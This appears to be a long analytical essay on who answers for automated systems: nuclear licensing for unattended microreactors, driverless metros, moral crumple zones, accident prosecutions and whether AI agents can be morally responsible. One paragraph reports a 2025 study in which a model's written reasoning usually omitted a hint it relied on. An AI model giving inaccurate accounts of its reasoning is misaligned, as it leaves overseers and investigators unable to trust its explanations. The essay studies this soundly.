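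A commenter also proposed that one person on each shift have authority over all operations. Everyone would report to that person, and no work on the plant would go ahead without that person's knowledge. The commenter argued that early nuclear accidents reflected how hard such plants are to manage. The NRC called the proposal "overly restrictive" and said that it would consider staff roles when it reviewed each design. A company may still appoint a shift manager with these powers. If it does not, an inquiry might find that authority was divided among several people.

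Someone who believes that responsibility lies upstream can accept that, because the licensee still answers for the plant. It is more of a problem for the NRC's position. The agency kept the power to depart from the licence for situations that nobody foresaw, and those are the situations in which people are most likely to disagree about what to do.

### Whether software counts

A commenter asked the NRC to add "digital software/controls" to the criterion on protective equipment. The NRC refused, saying the addition would not meet the rule's intent to ensure "highly robust mechanisms" against human error. In its view, only plants with such mechanisms should get the lighter treatment that comes with generally licensed operators.

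In another reply, however, the agency wrote that a plant might rely on automated systems to stay safe without human action. It let applicants decide whether to meet the criteria through automation, inherent characteristics or some other method. It also told a critic that the test is whether the plant relies on its operators for safety, not its degree of autonomy.

The NRC did not explain how these replies fit together. The most natural reading is that an applicant may rely on software but has to demonstrate that the particular system is robust enough. Adding software to the wording might have suggested that any digital control system would qualify. On this reading, an automatic trip with independent channels and fixed logic could qualify, but a program would not qualify just because it replaced the operator.

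Replacing an operator with software can still leave safety dependent on a judgement made during the accident, which a passive physical system avoids. Gravity drains a water tank in the same way whether or not anyone foresaw the accident, but a program may respond wrongly to readings that its developers did not plan for. If the program learned from data, the people involved before its deployment would have to answer for a rule that none of them wrote.

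### Microreactors with nobody on site

The proposed Part 57 goes further. It would replace the term "self-reliant" with "operator-independent", as Breakthrough Institute's *Part 57* explains. The NRC would let applicants include design features for running a reactor from outside the site boundary and for carrying out ordinary operations and safety functions autonomously. In the newsletter article *NRC Part 57*, genathekernel interprets this as allowing one operator, in theory, to run a whole fleet remotely with nobody at the reactors.

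The NRC doesn't expect to station a full-time inspector at any of these plants and would rely on targeted inspections. A company could also write its own fitness-for-duty programme if the reactor met the dose limit without operator action, or if no credible mistake by operators or maintenance staff could push the dose above it. Otherwise, the proposal would extend the usual kind of controls to people who never enter the plant. A fitness-for-duty programme would cover anyone who makes decisions about the plant's safety from a distance, and limits on working hours would apply to people who direct important work from a remote centre.

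Jeremy Bowen, who heads the NRC's Office of Advanced Reactors, said the risks would be closer to those of research and test reactors than to those of large power plants, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Unveils Part 57*. The comparison is fair for the amount of radioactive material involved but less helpful for remote operation. Research reactors normally run with licensed operators at their controls, so their safety record cannot show how well an unattended reactor would do. The NRC also expects permits to cover large areas, "including within population centers" (*Proposed Part 57*), so the estimate of the worst possible dose has to be right.

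The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that broadly supports the proposal, argues that the NRC should not require staffing meant for large plants if nobody has to act promptly to protect the public. But it points out that remote operation changes how people detect, diagnose and correct faults, and may create new human errors while removing old ones. It wants the NRC to explain what would replace resident inspectors, and how a company would show throughout a reactor's life that the reactor still does not need operators.

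As that last request shows, taking responsibility in advance has a weakness: the plant can change. A wall that sheds heat when the plant opens may later have insulation or new equipment against it. Part 53 partly deals with this by making the licensee responsible for ensuring that the plant still meets the criteria for a self-reliant facility. Somebody therefore has to keep checking the designers' decision for decades.

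Part 57 was apparently still a proposal in early December 2026. The executive order that led to it set 23 November as the deadline for a final rule. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026) reported two NRC notices published that day, and neither was Part 57.

### Whether the people upstream can carry the responsibility

The attorneys general of nine states and the District of Columbia criticised the proposal in *Comments of Attorneys General* (2026). They described many microreactor designs as largely untested and objected that the NRC was leaving its own work to industry. Applicants could choose their own quality assurance programmes and design standards, and define some regulatory terms. The proposal requires them to justify their definitions, but the attorneys general argued that case-by-case decisions would leave outsiders few objective standards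 for judging a design. They wrote that the NRC should slow down if it does not yet know enough to set such standards.

They also complain in their letter that the NRC has not explained how the companies that manufacture, build and operate a reactor would share liability for an accident. US law already provides pooled insurance for nuclear accidents, so victims could still be compensated. Accountability is harder to settle, because if one company builds a reactor at a factory in one state and another runs it remotely from a different state, each may be able to explain only part of what happened.

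These objections are aimed at the people who are supposed to take responsibility in advance, and do not show that an operator should be present. They matter more as the operator's role shrinks. A crew at a large plant may notice a mistake that the designers and the regulator both missed, but an unattended plant has no crew to do this, so the original review has to be good enough to make up for it.

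Mass production makes a hidden design fault more dangerous because every copy of the reactor shares it. If the fault causes an accident once in every 1,000 years of reactor operation, ten reactors would average one such accident a century, while 500 would average one every two years. Under the NRC's proposal, an applicant could ask for "generic finality", which would treat questions settled for one reactor as settled for later copies. This avoids repeating the same work, but it also means that a mistake in the first review can carry over to every copy. Standardisation does have a safety advantage, since engineers can correct a fault across the whole fleet once they find it.

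The NRC is taking on this work while losing experienced staff. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told a congressional hearing in May 2026 that the people leaving were the most senior, and that "interns and fellows" would replace them, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. The White House's 2027 budget proposal would cut nearly 200 more full-time posts. The NRC hopes to license a microreactor in six to twelve months.

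The agency is also narrowing the work of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of independent experts. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reported a rule that would limit the panel to reviews the NRC considers legally required and to "novel or noteworthy" safety issues. The rule would take effect in February 2027 unless significant objections arrived first. The panel's chairman supported the change. Concentrating on new features may be a good use of experts' time, but it also makes the panel less likely to question old assumptions that everyone has accepted.

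### Driverless metros

For more than forty years, driverless metros have placed responsibility on the people who design and manage the system rather than on a driver. The metro in Lille, in northern France, opened without drivers in 1983, and Copenhagen's followed in 2002. Paris finished converting its busiest line to driverless trains in 2012. On these lines, computers start and stop the trains and keep them apart. Staff in a control centre watch many trains at once and can stop them or send somebody to help.

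Passengers in a driverless vehicle know whom to hold accountable, even though nobody on board decides when to brake. The operating company has to explain a crash to investigators and the public, and the manufacturer may have to explain its design. This is good evidence that an organisation can answer for a machine's actions without a person approving each one.

In 2019, a driverless train on the Seaside Line in Yokohama, Japan, left a terminus in the wrong direction and hit the buffers about 25 metres away, injuring more than a dozen passengers. Investigators found that a broken wire had kept the command to change direction from reaching the motors, which stayed on their previous setting. Other equipment wrongly indicated that the direction had changed, so the system let the train leave. The designers had not designed the system to stop the train if that wire broke.

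The operating company put drivers on the trains while it dealt with the fault, and returned to driverless running about three months after the crash. There was no driver to blame, and the inquiry concentrated on the wiring and the design. But the accident also supports the warning that designers will miss something. A driver might have noticed immediately that the train was moving the wrong way, but with only 25 metres to brake in, might still not have prevented the crash.

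Metros also rely on the fact that a train can usually stop when its equipment detects a fault, and that a stopped train is usually safe. Many other operations do not meet this condition. Even on a metro, if a train stops in a smoke-filled tunnel, staff have to decide whether to move it or lead the passengers out, and which way they should go. Metro companies that have removed the driver therefore still keep people in control centres and train them for such emergencies.

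## The view that the person in the loop takes the blame without having control

The Yokohama train had no driver to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when a person is at the controls, the person nearest the machine tends to take the blame for a crash, even if they had little control over what it did. She calls this person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, because the blame they absorb protects the reputation of the technology.

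If Elish is right, a rule that a person must make the decision may provide somebody to punish without making anything safer.

### How blame and control come apart

Elish begins by describing how control has moved to the machine. In the Airbus airliners she describes, the pilot's stick sends commands to a computer, which moves the control surfaces and normally blocks any command that would stall the aircraft. Pilots spend most of the flight monitoring. The engineers who wrote the software years earlier also shape what the aircraft does.

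Legal responsibility has stayed with the pilot. A US aviation rule makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft and the final authority over it, and courts have consistently upheld this. For certification, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot takes over and fails, the software has still met its standard, so only the pilot is left to blame. Yet people handle sudden handovers badly, especially when they have had little practice flying by hand.

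The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 is one of her two main cases. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew stalled the aircraft, which crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. French investigators cited the pilots' responses, but also their training and the aircraft's feedback to the crew. American news outlets led with the pilots' confusion. One CNN story mentioned only in its second half that Airbus already knew about icing in these sensors and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this aircraft.

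Elish's other case is Three Mile Island. Within two weeks of the accident, a Los Angeles Times headline attributed it "primarily" to human error. The presidential commission found problems throughout the organisation, but wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". She points out that the water-level reading was misleading and that managers had kept the plant running for weeks with a recurring fault in its filters.

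Three Mile Island fits the argument less well than the airliner does. Elish writes that the operators lacked the information or authority to correct the fault. They certainly lacked information and misunderstood the state of the plant, but they had real control, with enough authority to override the automatic system and cut back the emergency pumps. Fair blame requires knowledge as well as control, so the case still supports her complaint, but "blame without control" does not describe it very well.

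Elish does not claim that every automated system produces a moral crumple zone. In the mid-1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the resulting lawsuits were against the manufacturer. The technicians had no way of knowing that the machine had delivered a dose, because it displayed an error instead. The accidents became public only nearly two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault. Elish concludes that operators are more likely to take the blame when an accident gets immediate publicity and they could see that something was wrong. Her claim is about public perceptions, mainly in the United States, but she expects them to influence official reports and the law.

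### Rules that require a human overseer

Ben Green of the University of Michigan makes a related argument about regulation in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Green surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals. Many concern programs that help officials decide about individuals, for example by scoring how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, fourteen stress that an official must keep discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

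Green argues that these policies assume people can recognise and correct bad recommendations. He found little evidence for this and much against it, including studies of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

Green argues that requiring oversight can do harm by making a flawed system look acceptable. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green objects that the score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does, the court's own concerns about errors and bias apply again.

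Oversight can also move accountability down the organisation. After Detroit police arrested a man based on a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the software and the police chief blamed the officers. The chief said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The detective and his commanding officer faced discipline. Green thinks the chief and the companies bore more of the responsibility, because they had put the system into use.

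He adds that oversight policies would reduce the accountability of leaders even if the overseers did their job well. This argument is less convincing for nuclear plants, where the licensee answers to the regulator for its equipment and its staff. When faulty instruments misled the operators of Purdue's reactor, for example, the NRC cited the university.

Green wants governments to keep human oversight, but he proposes that an agency first justify in writing its use of an algorithm, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and get public approval. This process is more like reactor licensing than like most of the policies he surveyed.

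The argument has since spread to commercial AI. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of a medical chatbot that recommends a drug the patient should not take. The nurse who was supposed to check the recommendation gets the blame for missing the error, while the company that supplied the chatbot disclaims responsibility for the harm. The paper argues by analogy with older disasters, so it shows how the pattern could arise in AI products but not how common it is.

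### Who was punished

If the person nearest the accident usually takes the blame, we would expect courts to punish mostly operators and spare the people who designed or managed the system. Some of the Uber, Chernobyl and Fukushima prosecutions fit this prediction better than others.

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. The software had failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian, and the car's automatic emergency braking was disabled. According to Elish, the local police chief said within days that Uber was probably not at fault, but would not rule out charges against Vasquez. A county prosecutor later cleared Uber of criminal charges (Awad, Levine and Bonnefon, 2020).

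Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, and she pleaded not guilty, as DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020) reported. On 28 July 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. The judge gave her three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

Vasquez had more control than the term "crumple zone" suggests. Riess and Sottile report in *Uber self-driving car test driver pleads guilty to endangerment* that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, found she had been watching television on her phone. She had denied using it. A driver watching the road could probably have braked in time. But the NTSB criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the inattention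 that long monitoring produces. The case therefore supports Elish's claim about whom the law punishes, but not the claim that the person punished lacked control.

The trial over the Chernobyl explosion of 26 April 1986 ended in July 1987. The Los Angeles Times' *6 Guilty in Chernobyl Blast, Sentenced to Labor Camps* reported that it was believed to be the first time any country had held nuclear plant officials criminally responsible for failing to ensure safety. The defendants' sentences below come from the same newspaper's *Chernobyl Director, 2 Aides Get 10 Years in Labor Camp*.

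| Defendant | Post | Main conviction | Years in labour camp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viktor Bryukhanov | Plant director | Gross safety violations; abuse of power | 10 |
| Nikolai Fomin | Chief engineer | Gross safety violations | 10 |
| Anatoly Dyatlov | Deputy chief engineer | Gross safety violations | 10 |
| Boris Rogozhkin | Shift chief | Safety violations; negligence | 5 |
| Alexander Kovalenko | Head of reactor No. 4 | Safety violations | 3 |
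| Yuri Laushkin | Senior engineer and inspector | Negligence | 2 |

All six defendants denied criminal guilt, though the three most senior accepted professional responsibility. The judge said that Bryukhanov, who reached the plant after the explosion, must bear the greatest blame. A theory that blame falls on the nearest operator would not predict this, but the comparison is incomplete because the shift supervisor and the operator at the reactor's controls had died of radiation sickness before the trial.

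However, the court convicted nobody who had designed the reactor. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the Soviet account in 1986 was that only flagrant rule-breaking could have turned the design's weaknesses into a disaster. Yet *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya, 2020) shows from declassified papers that the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, had known since July 1986 that the design was also at fault. The reactor's documents did not warn operators that the emergency shutdown system could increase the reactor's power instead of shutting it down when too few control rods were in the core. Dyatlov later accused the court of protecting the designers by moving the evidence about the design into a separate case. Soviet officials promised at least three more trials of more senior people, but none of the designers is known to have stood trial.

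In 1992, an advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) shifted the emphasis of its conclusions from the staff's actions to the faulty design of the control rods and safety systems. It also reported deficiencies in how the whole Soviet nuclear power industry regulated and managed safety.

Chernobyl is strong evidence that blaming staff can protect a technology, since the Soviet Union had more than a dozen other reactors of the same type. It is weaker evidence about automation, because the staff had switched off automatic safety equipment. The verdict also reflects the Soviet state. According to Time's *Judgment at Chernobyl*, conviction seemed "almost certain" before the trial. In *USSR*, a July 1987 analysis, the CIA judged that Soviet citizens were unlikely to accept that only the accused were to blame.

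The defendants in the criminal case over the Fukushima accident of March 2011 were executives. Japanese prosecutors twice declined to bring charges, according to DW's *Japan clears executives in Fukushima disaster case*, so court-appointed lawyers did. In February 2016, they charged three former leaders of Tokyo Electric Power Company (Tepco) with professional negligence resulting in death and injury: the chairman, Tsunehisa Katsumata, and two vice presidents, Ichiro Takekuro and Sakae Muto. The charges concerned 44 deaths, mainly of sick and elderly people during the evacuation.

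A Tokyo court acquitted all three in September 2019. The judge found that they could not have foreseen the earthquake and tsunami, according to World Nuclear News' *Court clears three former Tepco executives*. A higher court agreed in January 2023. Katsumata died in October 2024, and the Supreme Court upheld the other two acquittals in March 2025. Those acquittals became final on 11 March, exactly fourteen years after the accident, with nobody found criminally responsible (The Japan Times, 2025). The case was the only criminal trial to arise from the accident (Arab News, 2025).

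No operator took the blame at Fukushima, which counts against a general rule that the nearest person will be blamed. But the executives' defence suggests why people higher up are hard to convict. They knew of studies of the tsunami risk but said they did not manage daily operations and had trusted the people in charge of nuclear safety. An operator's mistake is usually easier to prove because it happens at a known time and often leaves a record.

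Three prosecutions in three legal systems cannot show how often operators take unfair blame. They are well known because the accidents were, and they leave out accidents after which nobody was charged. For example, no operator was prosecuted over the Three Mile Island accident, although the company pleaded guilty in 1984 to a charge about leak tests done beforehand.

### Experiments on dividing blame

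Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can keep the accident the same and change only who was driving. Awad and colleagues ran five studies in which people read about an imaginary car killing a pedestrian. In the most important versions, the car had a main driver and a second driver who monitored the first and could intervene. Each driver could be a person or a machine. On a 100-point scale, participants rated how blameworthy each driver was and, in most studies, how far each had caused the death.

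The first study used answers from 786 Americans recruited online. In one crash, the main driver kept the car on a safe course until the second driver swerved into a pedestrian. Participants mostly blamed the second driver, whether it was a person or a machine. In another, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in, so both had erred. Participants rated the person's blame about 17 points higher than the machine's.

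Adding a person also reduced the blame on the machine. As the main driver, the machine received a blame score of 57 when a person monitored it and 68 when another machine did, although it drove the same way in both cases. This is the best experimental support here for Elish's claim that the person protects the technology.

Other results count against her view. A machine that made the only mistake received most of the blame, so people do not simply blame whichever human is present. When both drivers erred, the person had a real chance to save the pedestrian, so a higher blame score for that person is not blame without control.

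The difference was also much smaller in a more representative sample. When 375 people read realistic newspaper articles about crashes in which both drivers erred, the person scored about 11 points higher than the machine. The difference was only 2.6 points in a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans who read the same kind of articles, with the machine scoring in the mid-60s. Participants also knew that the crashes were imaginary, and they did not hear the evidence and argument that a jury hears.

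Later work is mixed. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found that people hold a human more responsible for a morally bad outcome when the human's partner was an AI than when it was another person. This supports Elish, because the AI partner seems to increase the human's share of the responsibility.

But the result depends on what researchers compare, as *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) explains in a review of earlier experiments. In one set, people blamed automated drivers more than human ones in every situation tested. In another, based on real AI failures, participants saw more wrongdoing by the AI when there was a moral violation, but no more by the organisation, programmers or users behind it. That would be a different problem from the one Elish describes, because the operator would escape blame along with the people who could explain the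 system and change it.

### Whether the role or the principle is at fault

People who want a human decision-maker can accept most of this evidence, because they want someone who knows enough to judge the case and has enough authority to act. A pilot who is suddenly handed a failing aircraft is not in that position, and neither is a reactor operator whose manuals omit a dangerous flaw. Supporters of human decision-making can therefore reply that blame without control is a fault in the design of the role, and that a qualified person should still decide.

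Walter Marshall, who headed Britain's state electricity generator, made a similar criticism of Chernobyl in the Los Angeles Times (1986). He argued that a design should give operators "the most modest challenge possible", and that Chernobyl's did not. Elish accepts that holding people accountable is reasonable, because machines cannot answer to society in the same way, but she complains that "human error" usually means the operator's error and not the designer's.

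*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on people working with drone swarms in emergencies, associates moral crumple zones especially with people who rubber-stamp a machine's decisions. It contrasts this role with a better one, in which people have meaningful human control. That standard requires a system to respond to human reasons and its acts to be traceable to a person who understands the system. In the paper's example, people control the mission's purpose, its limits and the morally important classifications, but do not approve every drone movement.

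Green doubts that redesign can fully solve the problem. An agency usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to check its predictions. He argues that checking predictions is harder than making them, and that training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. But he leaves open how much improvement is possible, and mentions that people can do better if they make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion.

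His doubt is most persuasive for risk scores, where an official may not learn for years whether a prediction was right. A reactor operator, by contrast, can often compare one instrument with another and see within minutes whether an action has worked. The reply on behalf of human decision-makers is therefore reasonable in principle, but its supporters must show that organisations actually create roles with enough information, time and authority. Otherwise, the principle may mainly help companies and agencies defend roles that lack them.

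An experiment could help decide between the two readings by describing the same accident to different groups and changing only whether the operator could have prevented it. If average blame fell from 70 points to 20 when the operator had no real chance, people would be responding to control, and redesigning the role should make blame fairer. A fall from 70 to 60 would suggest that blame depends on the person's position, whatever they could have done. Awad and colleagues did not run this comparison.

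Accident records could provide a second test. Researchers would need to collect every serious accident involving automation in one industry over a fixed period, including those after which nobody was punished. For each person involved, they could then compare what investigators said the person knew and could have done with whether that person lost a job, a licence or a court case. If operators with good information and enough time still took most of the blame for faults in the design, badly designed roles would be only part of the problem.

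Green's claim about legitimacy needs a separate experiment. Researchers could ask officials to review the same flawed program and tell half of them that a person would check its decisions. If that half approved it more often, despite having no evidence that the checks worked, the promise of human review would be making unsafe systems easier to adopt.

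## Whether a computer system can be morally responsible

If a machine could deserve blame, the person working with it might receive less. The case for a human decision-maker assumes that software cannot be accountable. Accountability differs from moral responsibility, but the two are connected because a penalty that expresses blame makes little sense if its recipient could never deserve blame.

People who say that a machine cannot be morally responsible may mean that no system in use today qualifies, that no computer could ever qualify, or that treating a machine as responsible would be bad policy. These claims need different evidence. The first could become false if someone builds a more capable program, but no advance in software would refute a sound argument for the second. The third could be true even if some machines did deserve blame.

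### The usual conditions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) gives three conditions for moral responsibility that most accounts share: the person had some causal control over the outcome, could consider the consequences, and was free to choose. Many philosophers add that the person must be able to grasp moral reasons and be someone it makes sense to blame or punish. Causing the outcome and choosing freely are both part of control, so these five conditions reduce to four.

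John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza give the best-known account of control in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). Suppose an operator trips a reactor by hand one second before the automatic system would have done so. The reactor would have shut down whatever she did, yet she controlled her own action. Fischer and Ravizza therefore judge control by the process that led to the action. That process must respond to reasons. It must enable her to recognise reasons to act differently, some of them moral, across a range of situations, and it must be capable of leading her to act on them. It must also be her own, which they take to mean that she sees herself as the source of her actions and accepts that others can fairly blame her for them.

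The knowledge condition goes back to Aristotle, who excused people for what they did in ignorance of the facts, unless the ignorance was their own fault. An operator whose instruments show only a third of the reactor's true power is not to blame for running it above its power limit, unless she should have noticed the error.

Nomy Arpaly defends the condition about moral reasons. She holds that people deserve praise for a right action only if they did it for the reasons that make it right. If two operators each rightly trip a reactor, one to protect the town and the other to get home early, only the first deserves credit on this view.

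Peter Strawson's lecture *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) is the main source for the idea of a fit target. Strawson began with the feelings people have towards each other, such as resentment, gratitude and indignation. We drop our resentment when we learn that someone hurt us by accident. We don't see small children or people with severe delusions as people to resent at all, and instead try to manage, treat or train them. The question for machines is whether we could reasonably do anything except manage them. People do get angry at machines, but few would defend that anger once they had calmed down.

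### A trip circuit, a trained controller and a language-model agent

Suppose the flow of coolant through a reactor is slowly falling. Cutting reactor power would protect the fuel, but the grid operator reports that a nearby hospital has lost its backup generators and needs the plant's electricity for another twenty minutes. Three systems could respond: a hard-wired trip circuit, a neural network trained to adjust reactor power, and an imaginary agent built on a 2026 language model, with access to the instruments, the procedures and the grid operator's messages.

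| Condition | Trip circuit | Trained controller | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Fails | Disputed | Disputed, with a good case that it passes |
| Knowledge | Fails | Disputed for the reactor's state; fails for the hospital | Passes if knowledge needs no experience |
| Grasp of moral reasons | Fails | Fails | Disputed |
| Fit target of blame | Fails | Fails | Disputed; most philosophers would say it fails |

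The trip circuit responds only to the flow measurement and acts when the flow passes a fixed limit. It would do the same if the hospital did not exist. Its behavior can be explained without attributing beliefs or choices to it.

The trained controller is harder to classify. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, proposes that a system has free will if it acts on goals and beliefs, has alternatives to choose from, and controls its actions through those goals and beliefs. List's test for these conditions is whether treating the system as an agent that chooses explains its behaviour better. Thermostats and chess computers do not qualify, because a mechanical explanation works just as well. A small controller that corrects reactor power probably does not qualify either. A large one might contain an internal model of the reactor that engineers could describe only as what the controller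 "expects" to happen next. But however well engineers train it, it cannot respond to the hospital's needs unless its inputs include information about the hospital.

The language-model agent can read the message, work out how long the fuel can tolerate the lower flow, reduce power gradually and explain why. If the message had said the hospital's generators were working, it would probably have cut power at once. This is roughly the pattern that Fischer and Ravizza look for. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* reported in 2025 that the philosopher Frank Martela had applied conditions like List's to two agents built on language models, a program that plays the computer game Minecraft and an imaginary military drone, and that both met them. Martela's result depends heavily on the definition of free will, which List deliberately made easy to meet.

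A sceptic may object that the agent never had an alternative, because it runs on a computer whose every step follows from the last. List replies that alternatives exist at the level where we describe choices. The description "It wants to protect both the fuel and the hospital" fits many detailed states of the machine, which could lead to different actions. The sceptic can answer that the machine was in only one of those states. Fischer and Ravizza do not need to settle this, since the kind of control they describe does not require that the agent could have done otherwise.

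The agent's explanation may also be inaccurate. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic put hints into test questions and found that when the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may do better. People also misreport their own reasons, so an unreliable explanation does not rule out moral responsibility. It does more harm to accountability, because investigators need to know why the power fell when it did.

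Even philosophers who are open to machines being morally responsible have been cautious about existing ones. List says that moral responsibility requires the ability to think about right and wrong, as well as free will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most philosophers would not call current computers moral agents if that meant holding them responsible. However, that statement dates from a 2023 revision, before agents could do much of what the imaginary one does here. The trip circuit and the trained controller clearly do not qualify as morally responsible. The claim that the best agents of 2026 do not qualify either depends on arguments about what is missing behind their behaviour.

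### Whether a machine has intentions of its own

Deborah Johnson argued in *Computer systems* (2006) that computer behaviour meets four of the five traditional conditions of moral agency, but that computers cannot form intentions to act, because such intentions arise from an agent's freedom. In Johnson's view, computers carry the purposes of their designers and users, so they are not morally neutral in the way stones are, but they would do nothing without those people.

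Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, offers a way to answer this. On one well-known theory, intending something means having a plan to achieve it, and a plan need not come with any feeling. The agent at the reactor might plan to start a standby pump, then switch to a different plan when the pump fails. Its actions would be hard to explain without mentioning its plans.

Johnson could reply that all these plans serve a purpose that engineers gave the system. But an employee's plans also serve a purpose that her employer gave her, and she is still responsible for how she carries them out. The obvious difference is that she can refuse an order or resign. Language-model agents also refuse some requests, but because developers trained them to. The question is therefore whether a machine's goals can ever be its own if they came from somebody else.

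### Engineered goals

In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä (2016) observe that when philosophers name an ability that robots lack, engineers promise to add it. Hakli and Mäkelä therefore assume that engineers will one day supply every such ability, including consciousness, emotions and the power to reflect on one's own values. They argue that the robot might still not be responsible, because of how it got these abilities.

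Their argument relies on an example by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, because she values philosophy above everything else. Beth, her equally talented colleague, has thought carefully about her life and prefers a more varied one. Their dean wants more work from Beth and hires brainwashers, who secretly replace her values with Ann's. Beth now works like Ann, enjoys it, and approves of her new life whenever she reflects on it. Mele says that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, although their minds are now alike in every relevant way. If he is right, autonomy depends partly on a person's history.

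Hakli and Mäkelä think that a robot is in Beth's position. Learning from experience does not change this, because a robot needs a goal before it can learn anything. In reinforcement learning, for instance, engineers supply the reward function, a formula that scores results. The robot did not choose that goal and cannot get rid of it.

This objection needs some adjustment for language models. Developers use reward functions to train them, but a finished model usually runs without one and keeps the tendencies that training produced. The model generally cannot retrain itself, so the objection still applies to goals it cannot change.

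People don't choose their genes or upbringing, just as a robot doesn't choose its programming. Hakli and Mäkelä argue that the kind of influence matters, and that programming is closer to brainwashing than to growing up. They give the example of a soldier's son who adopts his father's values and kills for a living, but later rejects almost everything he believed and becomes a peace activist. They doubt that a robot could change its values in this way.

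However, they also accept Mele's view that a compelled value need not come from a person. That makes it harder to distinguish human beings from computer systems, since evolution gave us hunger, fear and attachment to our parents without our choosing them. Suppose parents could choose an embryo's genes to make their daughter unusually careful. If she grew up to be a negligent reactor operator, few people would excuse her because her parents had designed her temperament. They would ask whether she had been able to examine her own conduct and change it.

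This suggests that the important difference is the ability to revise one's values after acquiring them. Today's agents have little of that ability, but it is not obvious that every possible computer must lack it. Hakli and Mäkelä say they have explained a common intuition but have not settled the question. They returned to the argument in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), which also considers whether people and machines could be responsible together as a group.

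### Feeling and moral understanding

In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) argues that machines cannot be moral agents because they do not feel. Philosophers use the word "zombie" for an imaginary creature that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity and apologise for its mistakes without feeling sympathy or guilt. Véliz argues that it could not act for moral reasons, because nobody can understand what it means to hurt someone without knowing what pain is like. For a program that feels nothing, values are at most "items on a list". A robot that offers to carry someone's shopping is following an instruction, because it does not know how tired arms feel.

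Véliz also argues that a program can only pursue stand-ins for morality. If a programmer tells it never to make people cry, it will not vaccinate a child. The programmer can add an exception for vaccinations, but another case that nobody thought of will come up. Engineers face the same difficulty when they try to list the ways a plant can fail.

Language models have made part of this argument outdated. Véliz wrote in 2021 that you cannot persuade an algorithm with good reasons, only program it. But a 2026 agent will often change its plan when a user points out a harm it had overlooked, and it would have no trouble with the vaccination example. Véliz could still say that the agent does not feel the force of the reason.

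Semler gives the most detailed reply, arguing that an entity without experiences could still act, have moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand them. Pain is the hardest case, but a being that had never felt it could still know that people in pain want it to stop, that pain changes how they behave and that causing it is wrong. Semler tests understanding by abilities that don't seem to need feeling, such as following an explanation of why an act is wrong, putting it in one's own words and reaching the right conclusion in a similar case.

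Véliz thinks people can sympathise with pains they have never felt because they know what some pain is like. Someone who has never given birth, for example, can sympathise with a woman in labour. Semler asks why a little experience should help so much. People cannot tell from ordinary sadness what depression is like, and nobody knows how an octopus suffers, but we can still understand why it is wrong to make one suffer.

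A shift supervisor has probably never had radiation sickness. She knows how serious it is from training and accident reports, which a language model could also learn from. But she has been ill and frightened, and it is hard to say how much of her understanding depends on that. Psychopaths can reason well but feel little guilt or sympathy, and Véliz takes them as evidence that intelligence without moral emotion is not enough for moral agency. Semler replies that they may be moral agents who behave badly, or that defects in their self-control, rather than their lack of moral emotion, may explain their failings.

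Semler admits that no existing entity has moral understanding without consciousness, so her view is partly speculative. She says that simple chatbots do not qualify, and mainly hopes to shift the burden of proof. Véliz argues that moral responsibility requires feeling, but even if she is right, this rules out all computers only if none could ever feel. She suspects that feeling may need a biological body but does not claim to have proved it, and she allows that more human-like machines might one day call for caution.

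### Whether punishment makes sense

Robert Sparrow's paper *Killer Robots* (2007) concerns an autonomous weapon that does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. Sparrow considers blaming the programmers, the commanding officer or the weapon, and finds a problem with each. He argues that the weapon cannot be responsible because responsibility requires the possibility of punishment, and something that cannot suffer cannot be punished.

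A person can deserve blame even when nobody can punish them. An operator whose recklessness causes an explosion is still to blame if she dies in it. This example does not refute Sparrow's argument, because the operator was the kind of being that others could have punished. On this view, a machine that feels nothing is not that kind of being.

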